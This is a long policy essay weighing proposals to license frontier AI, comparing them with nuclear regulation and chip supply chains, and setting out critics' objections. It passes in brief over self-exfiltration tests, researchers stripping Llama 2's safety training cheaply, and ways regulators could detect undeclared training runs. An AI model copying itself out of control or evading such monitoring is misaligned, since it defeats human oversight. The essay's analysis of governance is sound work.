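# Can licensing govern AI? Computing power, capital and the comparison with nuclear programmes

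## Licences, computing power and the nuclear precedent

AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get a government's permission before building or releasing a powerful AI system, much as an electricity company needs permission before building a nuclear reactor. Supporters point out that producing a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity and money, all of which governments can find and restrict. Opponents reply that an AI model is software, which a small firm can develop on rented computers and anyone with the file can copy. Both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether governments can license the most expensive models, whether they can license cheaper models of similar ability, and whether one country can do either alone. Showing that governments can license the most expensive models does not settle the other two questions.

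### The proposal of May 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. One senator asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they could make any. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman said he would start with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He would also require audits by outside experts and safety tests before a model's release, such as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted the scrutiny to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use, would not need licences,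 though some lighter rules might still apply to them.

Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody in America can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes. Senator Josh Hawley had wondered in his opening remarks whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atom bomb. Power plants and bombs call for quite different institutions, and the debate since then has often shifted from one comparison to the other.

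Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, asking Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She saw no need for a new agency, although under Graham's questioning she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a field. In reply, Altman narrowed his proposal considerably. He said he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023.

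Six days later, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced systems, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. The AI agency would inspect any effort above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

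Altman had changed his emphasis by May 2025, when he testified before the Senate again and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) compared the two appearances. Others have kept working on the licensing proposal, and it should be judged on its merits, whatever OpenAI now prefers.

### What a licence is

A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before doing something the law otherwise forbids. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Registration, reporting and audits are often called licensing too, but they are weaker because none of them, by itself, lets the government refuse permission. Through registration, a government learns who is active in a field, and through reporting it learns what they are doing. In an audit, an outsider checks the work against a standard.

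Under liability rules, a company is free to act but must pay if it harms someone. The prospect of paying damages may make companies take care in advance, but damages beyond what they could pay give them no further incentive. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the worry that an advanced system could cause harm so severe that a rule applied only afterwards would come too late.

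A licence usually includes the weaker instruments, since its conditions can require reports and audits. But companies can be required to report or undergo audits without needing a licence. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first legal measure to single out AI models by the computing power used to train them. It required companies to report on such models but not to ask permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

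Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use "approval regulation" to mean the licensing and certification a product needs before it reaches the market, and they offer three American models. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. Mark and Scher expect that approval regulation of AI could survive a free-speech challenge under the US constitution. They worry more about how long it would take, because Congress would first have to pass a new law and agencies write rules slowly.

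### What a government could license

Building and using an AI model takes three stages. The developer first secures a large number of chips, either its own or a cloud provider's. It then trains the model, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them by working through enormous quantities of data. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. The third stage is deployment, when people use the finished model. Running it to answer questions or do work is called inference.

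A government could require permission at any of these stages, and from different parties.

| What the licence covers | Who applies | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | The AI company | All large-scale development by that company |
| A training run | The AI company | The making of one particular model |
| A release | The AI company | Public access to a finished model, or publication of its weights |
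| A data centre | The owner of the site and its chips | Large-scale training at that site |
| A cloud service | The firm that rents out computers | Rental of large amounts of computing power |
| A chip export | The seller of the chips | Supply of hardware to a foreign buyer |

Licences for data centres, training and release can be combined. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and then a third to offer the model to customers. At each step the regulator could attach conditions, such as protection against theft of the model's weights during training or tests for dangerous abilities before release.

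The choice of what to license determines when the government can refuse. If only release needs a licence, a dangerous model may already exist on a poorly guarded server, where, as Smith notes, a rival state could steal it. The form of release also matters, because a company that keeps its weights and answers customers' requests from its own machines can cut off access the day it loses its licence. Once a company has published the weights, making what the field calls an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies. Revoking the licence then achieves very little, so control depends on the decision made before publication.

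### Measuring a training run

Any licensing scheme also has to say which models it covers. The criterion usually proposed is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer (strictly, a "floating-point operation", on numbers with a decimal point). Pistillo and colleagues liken the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed.

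So the compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed actually achieved, times the duration. Take 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so let them achieve 40 per cent of that on average. Let the run last 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

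The numbers are rounded for illustration, but the total is near the reporting threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ FLOP, which this run would cross if it continued for another 45 days. Half as many chips running for twice as long would perform the same number of operations. A developer could therefore avoid a limit on the size of a data centre by training for longer in a smaller one, though a limit on total operations would still apply.

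A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It suits licensing because a developer can do the calculation above before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be the "easiest" line to draw, though perhaps not the best. He preferred to license models by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a licence for training has to be based on something known in advance, while a licence for release can be based on tests.

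Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. It does not capture some risks, and better training methods can produce equally capable models with fewer operations, which is why Altman said the threshold would have to move. Pistillo and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out models for closer examination, with a procedure for updating it. That seems right, because falling below the threshold does not show that a model is safe.

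### Licensing power plants

Graham's power plant and Hawley's bomb belong to different bodies of law, and it took the United States two attempts to separate them.

The U.S. Congress's first attempt, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created what Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call "a virtual Government monopoly". A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, along with the plants that produced it. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, modestly for most reactor fuel and much further for weapons.) Congress exempted research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, an early counterpart to the compute threshold. The Act allowed licences to use atomic energy, revocable at any time, but the Commission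 could issue one only after reporting to Congress on the proposed use and waiting ninety days.

Eight years later Congress reversed course, mostly out of fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called the "nuclear power race". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own and run reactors under licence. Commercial licences could last up to forty years and were closed to companies under foreign control. Holders had to follow the Commission's safety standards and hand over technical information on request. The government still kept ownership of the nuclear fuel. In AI, by contrast, private companies own the chips and the weights, so a licensing agency would start without the control over essential material that the Commission had from the beginning.

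The Commission licensed reactors in two steps. It issued a construction permit if it accepted a utility's safety analysis, and an operating licence once the finished plant met its requirements. According to Walker and Wellock, officials had to judge each application separately because reactor designs were too new and varied for general standards. They granted conditional permits before all the safety questions had been answered. Reactors were thus licensed while the technology was immature, which counts against the objection that AI is too immature to license, though it helped that there were few applicants. By August 1955 only five companies or consortia had announced plans to build a plant.

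The same history is also a warning about giving a regulator conflicting duties. Congress had told the Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In one early case, the Commission permitted an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie although its own expert advisers had reservations. It gradually lost credibility as a regulator, and the NRC eventually took over the licensing.

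The 1954 definition of a facility that could be licensed expressly excluded atomic weapons, so a private firm could not apply for a licence to build one. Congress made it a crime for anyone to make or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's own programme, which needed the President's consent at least once a year.

### Keeping civil programmes civil

A national licence also does nothing about other countries, so governments built a second system around the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to make or receive them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) guide to its articles. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, also requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts material from peaceful uses to weapons.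 The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

Suppliers add a further barrier through export controls, which require a government's permission to send a technology abroad. American firms may export a reactor only under an agreement between the two governments. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count such arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and in return agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The barrier is imperfect, since nine states now have nuclear weapons, but it has worked far better than many people expected in the 1960s.

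The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not license weapons programmes. The five nuclear powers it recognises need no permit for their arsenals, and its other members have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep the commitments they have made, while national regulators license power plants. The body that OpenAI described in 2023 would have gone further than the IAEA, because it could have restricted the deployment of a company's system. That power is closer to the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has over plants in the United States.

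Whether either system can carry over to AI depends partly on what would count as diversion. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They draw the nuclear line too sharply. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and some countries reprocess spent fuel for civil purposes, which is a large part of why inspectors are needed. Still, an inspector can measure how far a batch of uranium has been enriched, and weapons-grade material in a civil plant is grounds for suspicion. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for model weights. Klyman and Piliero do accept that advanced AI, like a bomb, cannot be made without scarce physical inputs, and that governments can control who gets the chips.

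## The case that scarce chips make AI licensable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for controlling AI through its hardware. It compares four inputs to a model: data, algorithms (the training methods, written as code), skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which others can copy almost for free once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA. Compute, by contrast, requires chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories.

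The paper has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. They disagree about which controls would be desirable and do not propose a particular licensing scheme. They claim that if governments want to control an input to advanced AI, compute is the best choice.

They also explain why governments should not wait and regulate only how people use finished models, as they do with most products. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, especially if the model were stolen. Even a small use can do great harm. One person could, for example, ask a model to design a pathogen and then send the design anywhere.

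### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable if an outsider can find a large concentration of it without the owner's help. The cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the earlier calculation draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Its owner needs building permits and a large power supply, and satellites can usually see the site. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. They admit that an owner could hide one underground or inside a factory. A satellite picture also cannot show what the computers are doing, and most large data centres hold machines that have little to do with AI. Detection will become harder if developers learn to split a training run efficiently among many smaller sites.

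Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two customers also cannot use the same processing time, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm. But the power to exclude belongs first to the chip's owner, so a regulator has to work through that owner or through the firm that will sell the owner more chips.

Thresholds are practical because computing power can be measured in a way that a research team's talent cannot. An inspector can count a site's chips, look up their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data, and work out what the site could train. The run in the earlier example took 20,000 chips 100 days. A site with 1,000 of the same chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, so the inspector could rule it out as the location for such a run.

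Such a count still misses some risks. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A specialised model of that size could conceivably help someone design a pathogen, and a threshold set for the largest general models would miss it. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and think control over compute works best where the risk comes from a few general models that need enormous amounts of it.

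The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan used those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. Competitors cannot quickly replace such firms, since the ultraviolet machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore control them without restricting phones, laptops or games consoles.

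### Chips compared with uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants process the uranium for reactors or bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use them to train a model that may fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors can take measurements along the way.

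They then concede that the two sequences do not quite match. A centrifuge is a machine that processes uranium and a chip is a machine that processes data, so on this reading a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium.

| Nuclear programme | AI, as first compared | AI, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ore and yellowcake | Raw materials and chips | Training data |
| Centrifuge | No counterpart | A single chip |
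| Enrichment plant | The training process | A data centre |
| Enriched uranium | The trained model | The trained model's weights |

The correction matters more than they acknowledge. IAEA inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it. Inspectors could not do this for training data, because a developer can copy data without removing any. Controls on centrifuges are a closer parallel. Analysts use a country's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2,000 days in the example above are the same kind of estimate for a data centre.

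Chips have some advantages over nuclear equipment as a target for licensing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that they are hard to stockpile because each generation falls behind within a few years. Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays usable in storage. A company must keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, which gives the seller's government continuing influence. Belfield, who was also a lead author of the 2024 paper, adds that each kind of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

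Other differences count against the analogy. Chips give off no radiation, which inspectors use to identify uranium, so a detector at a port cannot pick them out. A capable model also has thousands of uses, compared with few for enriched uranium.

The most serious difference is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can use them without the chips needed for training. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, which is why leaked designs have not destroyed the non-proliferation system. Safeguards built into a model offer little protection once someone has its weights. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with $200 and a single chip. They conclude that governments should set up controls before anyone publishes dangerous weights. Nuclear controls, by contrast, developed piecemeal over decades,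 often after a crisis.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies training data. Under their proposal, anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres to check the inventory and would watch camera feeds that reveal tampering. They would also verify that old chips had been disposed of, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then sell them. New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, would let a chip report its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and would shut the chip down unless an authority kept renewing its permission.

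Hendrycks and colleagues expect these locks to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but not to end smuggling. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and consider it implausible that AI companies could keep their secrets from a rival superpower. Their licence covers only the trade in chips, so a company that had bought its chips legally could still train any model it liked. A government worried about AI developers would need another kind of licence.

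### Licences for developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed a licensing scheme two months after Altman's testimony. They describe three ways to get companies to follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, which they think is unlikely to be enough. A regulator could punish violations. Or the law could require a licence before a company widely deploys a frontier model, and perhaps before it develops one.

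Like Smith, they want a development licence partly because thieves can take a model before its launch. They add that companies use new models internally, and let outside testers try them, well before public release. Some models may never go on sale, because their owners prefer to sell what the models invent. Models can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

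American law already requires permission for some kinds of research. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, assess who might gain access to these materials and allow inspections.

To keep a deployment licence, a company would have to test its model for dangerous abilities, such as designing biochemical weapons, and for how reliably it does what its users and developers intend. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine how widely the company could release it and with what safeguards. The company would repeat the assessment if it later learned something important. A development licence could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

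Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other rules seem inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too heavily. A regulator would first need agreed standards, reliable tests and expert staff. Otherwise it would depend on the companies for information, and they might come to control the regulator.

### A licensed run from purchase to release

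Combined, these proposals would give a regulator several chances to intervene. Suppose a company wants to train a model above the compute threshold.

A company starts by buying chips. The seller applies for a licence and records the transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for the registry at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The regulator sees who is accumulating chips and can block the sale. If the company already has enough chips, the regulator can only threaten to withhold the next generation. Belfield thinks that threat is the main reason companies would cooperate.

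The company then installs the chips and reports the site. Biden's executive order required such reports for clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example. The example's 20,000 chips fall far below that threshold but could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. Site reports alone would have missed a run that the order's other threshold covered, so a regulator needs reports on both sites and training runs. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider would have to identify the company and report the job.

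Before training begins, the company submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run will be acceptably safe, much as operators of nuclear plants do. The company describes the abilities it expects the model to have, its plans for testing and how it will protect the weights. The regulator can refuse permission or demand better security first. Belfield suggests using five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop organised cybercriminals.

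Stopping a dangerous model costs least before it is trained, but at that point the regulator has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a language model predicts the next word. These laws predict much less reliably which skills will appear.

Training takes months, which gives regulators time to check it. The data centre reports how heavily its chips are being used. An auditor can also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a slow answer may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run. Network traffic is another clue, because a model that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while training mostly reads data stored on the site. Developers usually save copies of the model during training, and evaluators can test these before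 the run ends. If something looks wrong, the regulator can order the company to stop and the data centre to cut off the company's access.

Sastry and colleagues also imagine chips that would start a large run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call this idea speculative. An order to the data centre's owner would have most of the same effect.

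Independent testers examine the finished model. The regulator can then demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training, or forbid the model's release. A ban on release would not stop the company from using the model internally unless its development licence also prohibited that.

After a company releases a model, the regulator can still have the service shut down, provided the company has not published the weights. If the weights are public, a user may need only a few dozen chips to run a copy, far too few for anyone to notice.

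### Who makes the chips in 2026

The argument above assumes that the regulator's own country, or its allies, control the supply of chips. Most of the market shares that Sastry and colleagues relied on cover 2020 to 2023. In 2020, for instance, TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for the more advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share is probably the least useful guide today, because Alphabet and Amazon design AI chips too. But both still have their chips made by outside manufacturers, chiefly TSMC, and a regulator needs only one bottleneck that every producer has to pass through.

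China is trying to build a supply chain that avoids the bottlenecks. In 2024, Belfield expected this to take years, if not decades. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designs to take nearly all of it.

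These figures describe what Chinese customers buy, so domestic firms could reach 90 per cent either by making many chips or because their customers cannot get foreign ones. The second seems to be at least part of the reason. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei had moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but also admitted that supply could not keep up. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that customers will be able to buy the chip in 2027.

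Memory is another constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing this memory in volume. Huawei ships its own but does not say who makes it.

There are only rough estimates of the chips' quality. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site, puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models. The 910C has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that Nvidia designed its recent chips to handle. Training mostly uses numbers with more bits, so the gap there is probably smaller.

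A slower chip makes a frontier model more expensive to train, but not impossible. If Huawei's chip trained models at two-thirds of the H100's speed, a developer would need 50% more chips, plus more electricity and more effort to coordinate them. China's manufacturer SMIC makes the 910C without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, on a 7-nanometre process that falls just inside the range Sastry and colleagues count as high-end. Sastry and colleagues noted that some analysts thought this possible, though considerably less efficient. The number of chips China can make each year therefore matters as much as their speed, and market shares do not measure that number.

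The United States can license a data centre in Texas even if China makes its own chips. The site would still be visible, and inspectors could still count its chips and order its owner to turn them off. China could license its own developers in the same way. But Chinese chips weaken the threat to withhold chips from a foreign developer, which makes it harder for a few allied countries to set conditions for everyone else.

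### If the bottleneck is temporary

Supporters of chip controls can accept most of this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may affect when a dangerous ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. They expect falling training costs to bring any given ability within reach of more people. In the meantime, governments and companies could use the strongest models, which would still be under control, to repair software and improve defences against disease before weaker, uncontrolled models can do much damage.

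The plan works only if the best models continue to need far more compute than the rest, which would keep defenders ahead. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less useful if extra compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved dramatically or if developers could train across scattered sites.

Anderljung and colleagues collected some early cases of how long others took to catch up with a new AI system. DeepMind appears to have trained Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and publish the result. Anderljung and colleagues found that others generally matched or improved on a new system within one to two years. No licensing system was in force in these cases, so they show how long a lead lasted without one, and a licence would have to extend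 that lead.

Restrictions on chips may also undo some of the delay they cause. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that cutting off China would give it more reason to build a separate supply chain. The growth of Huawei and Cambricon fits that warning, although China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls. Domestic licences for developers would not encourage foreign chipmakers in the same way, but they might lead some companies to train their models in countries with looser rules.

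## The case that licensing will fail or do harm

Supporters of chip controls concede that licences may only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Most critics answer that the delay would be too short to make licensing worthwhile, and some would object even if it were long.

### Cheap models and unlicensed developers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a malicious developer would train a model without a licence. To prevent that, a government would have to monitor data centres, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper. Eventually, so many people would be able to afford a model of any given ability that no one could police them all. They allowed that licensing only the largest training runs might be more workable, but expected even that to delay the problem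 by a few years at most.

Their example of a cheap model was Falcon, then one of the most capable language models that anyone could download. Its developers trained it on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days:

384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

Amazon's cloud service charged between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour for an A100, so the run would have cost about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor put it at less than $1 million, since bulk customers usually pay less than the hourly price. Their estimate covers only the chips for the final run and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

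Falcon was well behind the frontier even in 2023. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, the run took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months before, took roughly 10²⁵ or more, at least forty times as much. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the training cost of the latest open-weight models has since passed $100 million. Training a competitive model now costs far more, even though the cost of matching Falcon has fallen.

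Supporters of licensing can therefore reply that Falcon is the wrong test. *Frontier AI Regulation* reserves licences for models that could seriously threaten public safety, and a model like Falcon would not have needed one. The scheme also does not rely on criminals to apply, because a criminal who wants thousands of chips has to get them from a manufacturer or a cloud provider, and those firms risk losing their business if they break the law.

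The difficulty with this reply is that a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would stay just as dangerous when better models appeared. If the government raises its threshold as the frontier advances, it will eventually exempt such models, but if it leaves the threshold alone, thousands of developers will eventually need licences. By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was little time left to gain. They wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most.

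Governments may also lack the means to run a licensing scheme. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that they would need a dedicated agency, clear rules about who must apply, and agreed tests, all of which could take years to set up. A model can also become more capable after passing its tests, when users train it further or connect it to other software. But HAI sees many of the same problems in registration, disclosure and audits, so these problems give little reason to prefer those weaker rules to licensing.

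### Whether anyone controls an essential input

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear materials to countries that want power stations and refuse them to countries that want bombs. This works only if members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does.

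Chips are the closest parallel in AI to nuclear materials. Horowitz and Kahn accept that very few firms can make the best chips, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and they cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China despite export controls. The controls also make it more profitable to develop a substitute. Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. And if open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a government has less reason to stockpile the best chips.

 

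The nuclear comparison suggests a reply. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries have the plant to enrich it. By Belfield's count, many steps in chipmaking have fewer suppliers than any item on the nuclear control list. Nuclear controls leaked too, but they still slowed the bomb's spread. But the comparison does not help with a finished model, because a thief needs only a copy of its weights.

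Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the bomb's strategic value is binary, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They say AI is more like engines or aircraft carriers, whose value rises gradually with quality and number. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

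If they are right, no single model marks the point at which a country "has" AI, so governments have no obvious threshold to enforce. But leaks also matter less if the value of AI builds up gradually. One smuggled bomb can transform a country's position, while a thousand smuggled chips improve it only a little. The argument therefore counts heavily against a system meant to keep AI from some countries altogether, but much less against a licence that makes a company test its model before release.

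Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on existing regulators and international standards. Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, the law of the sea and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is an odd choice for opponents of nuclear-style control, since it forbids the sale of a new drug until it has approved it. They seem to object mainly to requiring permission for a general technology rather than for a particular product.

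Klyman and Piliero also doubt that governments can contain AI, and propose limiting what countries do with it. They suggest that the United States and China promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, as the two countries promised in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Countries could warn one another before large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. At home, companies would have to assess a model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it.

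### What one country can do alone

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) objects to controls on who may build more capable AI systems, because researchers publish their methods, companies sell computing power around the world, and no country can limit what the others build. He does not object to rules on how banks, hospitals, employers or the police use AI. Governments already make such rules, and they can enforce them because the users are within their territory.

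Koonin gives three reasons to expect such controls to fail. The first is that inspectors would have little to find. Nuclear programmes need large plants and leave traces in the air and ground. Biological weapons programmes leave fewer traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin argues that AI leaves none. He says "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer, and that training a model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) on rented computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast.

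That is plausible for a model of 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, but wrong for the largest training runs, which still need sites big enough for satellites to see. Koonin's example supports the claim that governments will struggle to license cheaper models. He extends that claim to frontier models without showing that the same problem arises there.

He also expects governments to break any agreement that requires large sacrifices. Countries have repeatedly missed their greenhouse gas targets, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly, so the rules would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least. Finally, he doubts that voters would accept restraint for long, because limits on AI, unlike a ban on new bombs, might delay a cancer treatment.

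The last argument is weaker than he thinks. Patients want new drugs too, and Congress has made drug companies wait for approval for decades without a successful revolt. Licensing asks a company to meet conditions, and most companies that meet them can go ahead. The argument about self-interest is harder to answer, though the number of countries that matter may be small. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Neither can constrain the other by passing a law, but each can license its own companies. If some of the most dangerous models come from those companies, licensing has some value even without a treaty.

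Koonin replies that companies can leave. Banks submit to supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. But a frontier company needs a steady supply of new chips and cannot quickly move a data centre. As long as the supervisor's government and its allies control the chips, their power to cut off a company's supply resembles a central bank's power over a commercial bank.

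Koonin wants leading companies to record their models' abilities, tests and accidents and make the records available to a government body in confidence, rather than seek approval before release. He praises the bank examiner's power to demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. If a company refused such a demand, the government would have to back down or stop the company, and stopping the company would be close to revoking a licence. Koonin would also protect infrastructure against AI attacks, fund research into how models work, and keep American companies at the frontier. He supports international agreements only on narrow uses, such as the design of biological weapons or attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

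### Chips have more uses than uranium

In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and power stations. Inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring how households use the electricity. Electricity is the general-purpose technology, and the controls don't cover it.

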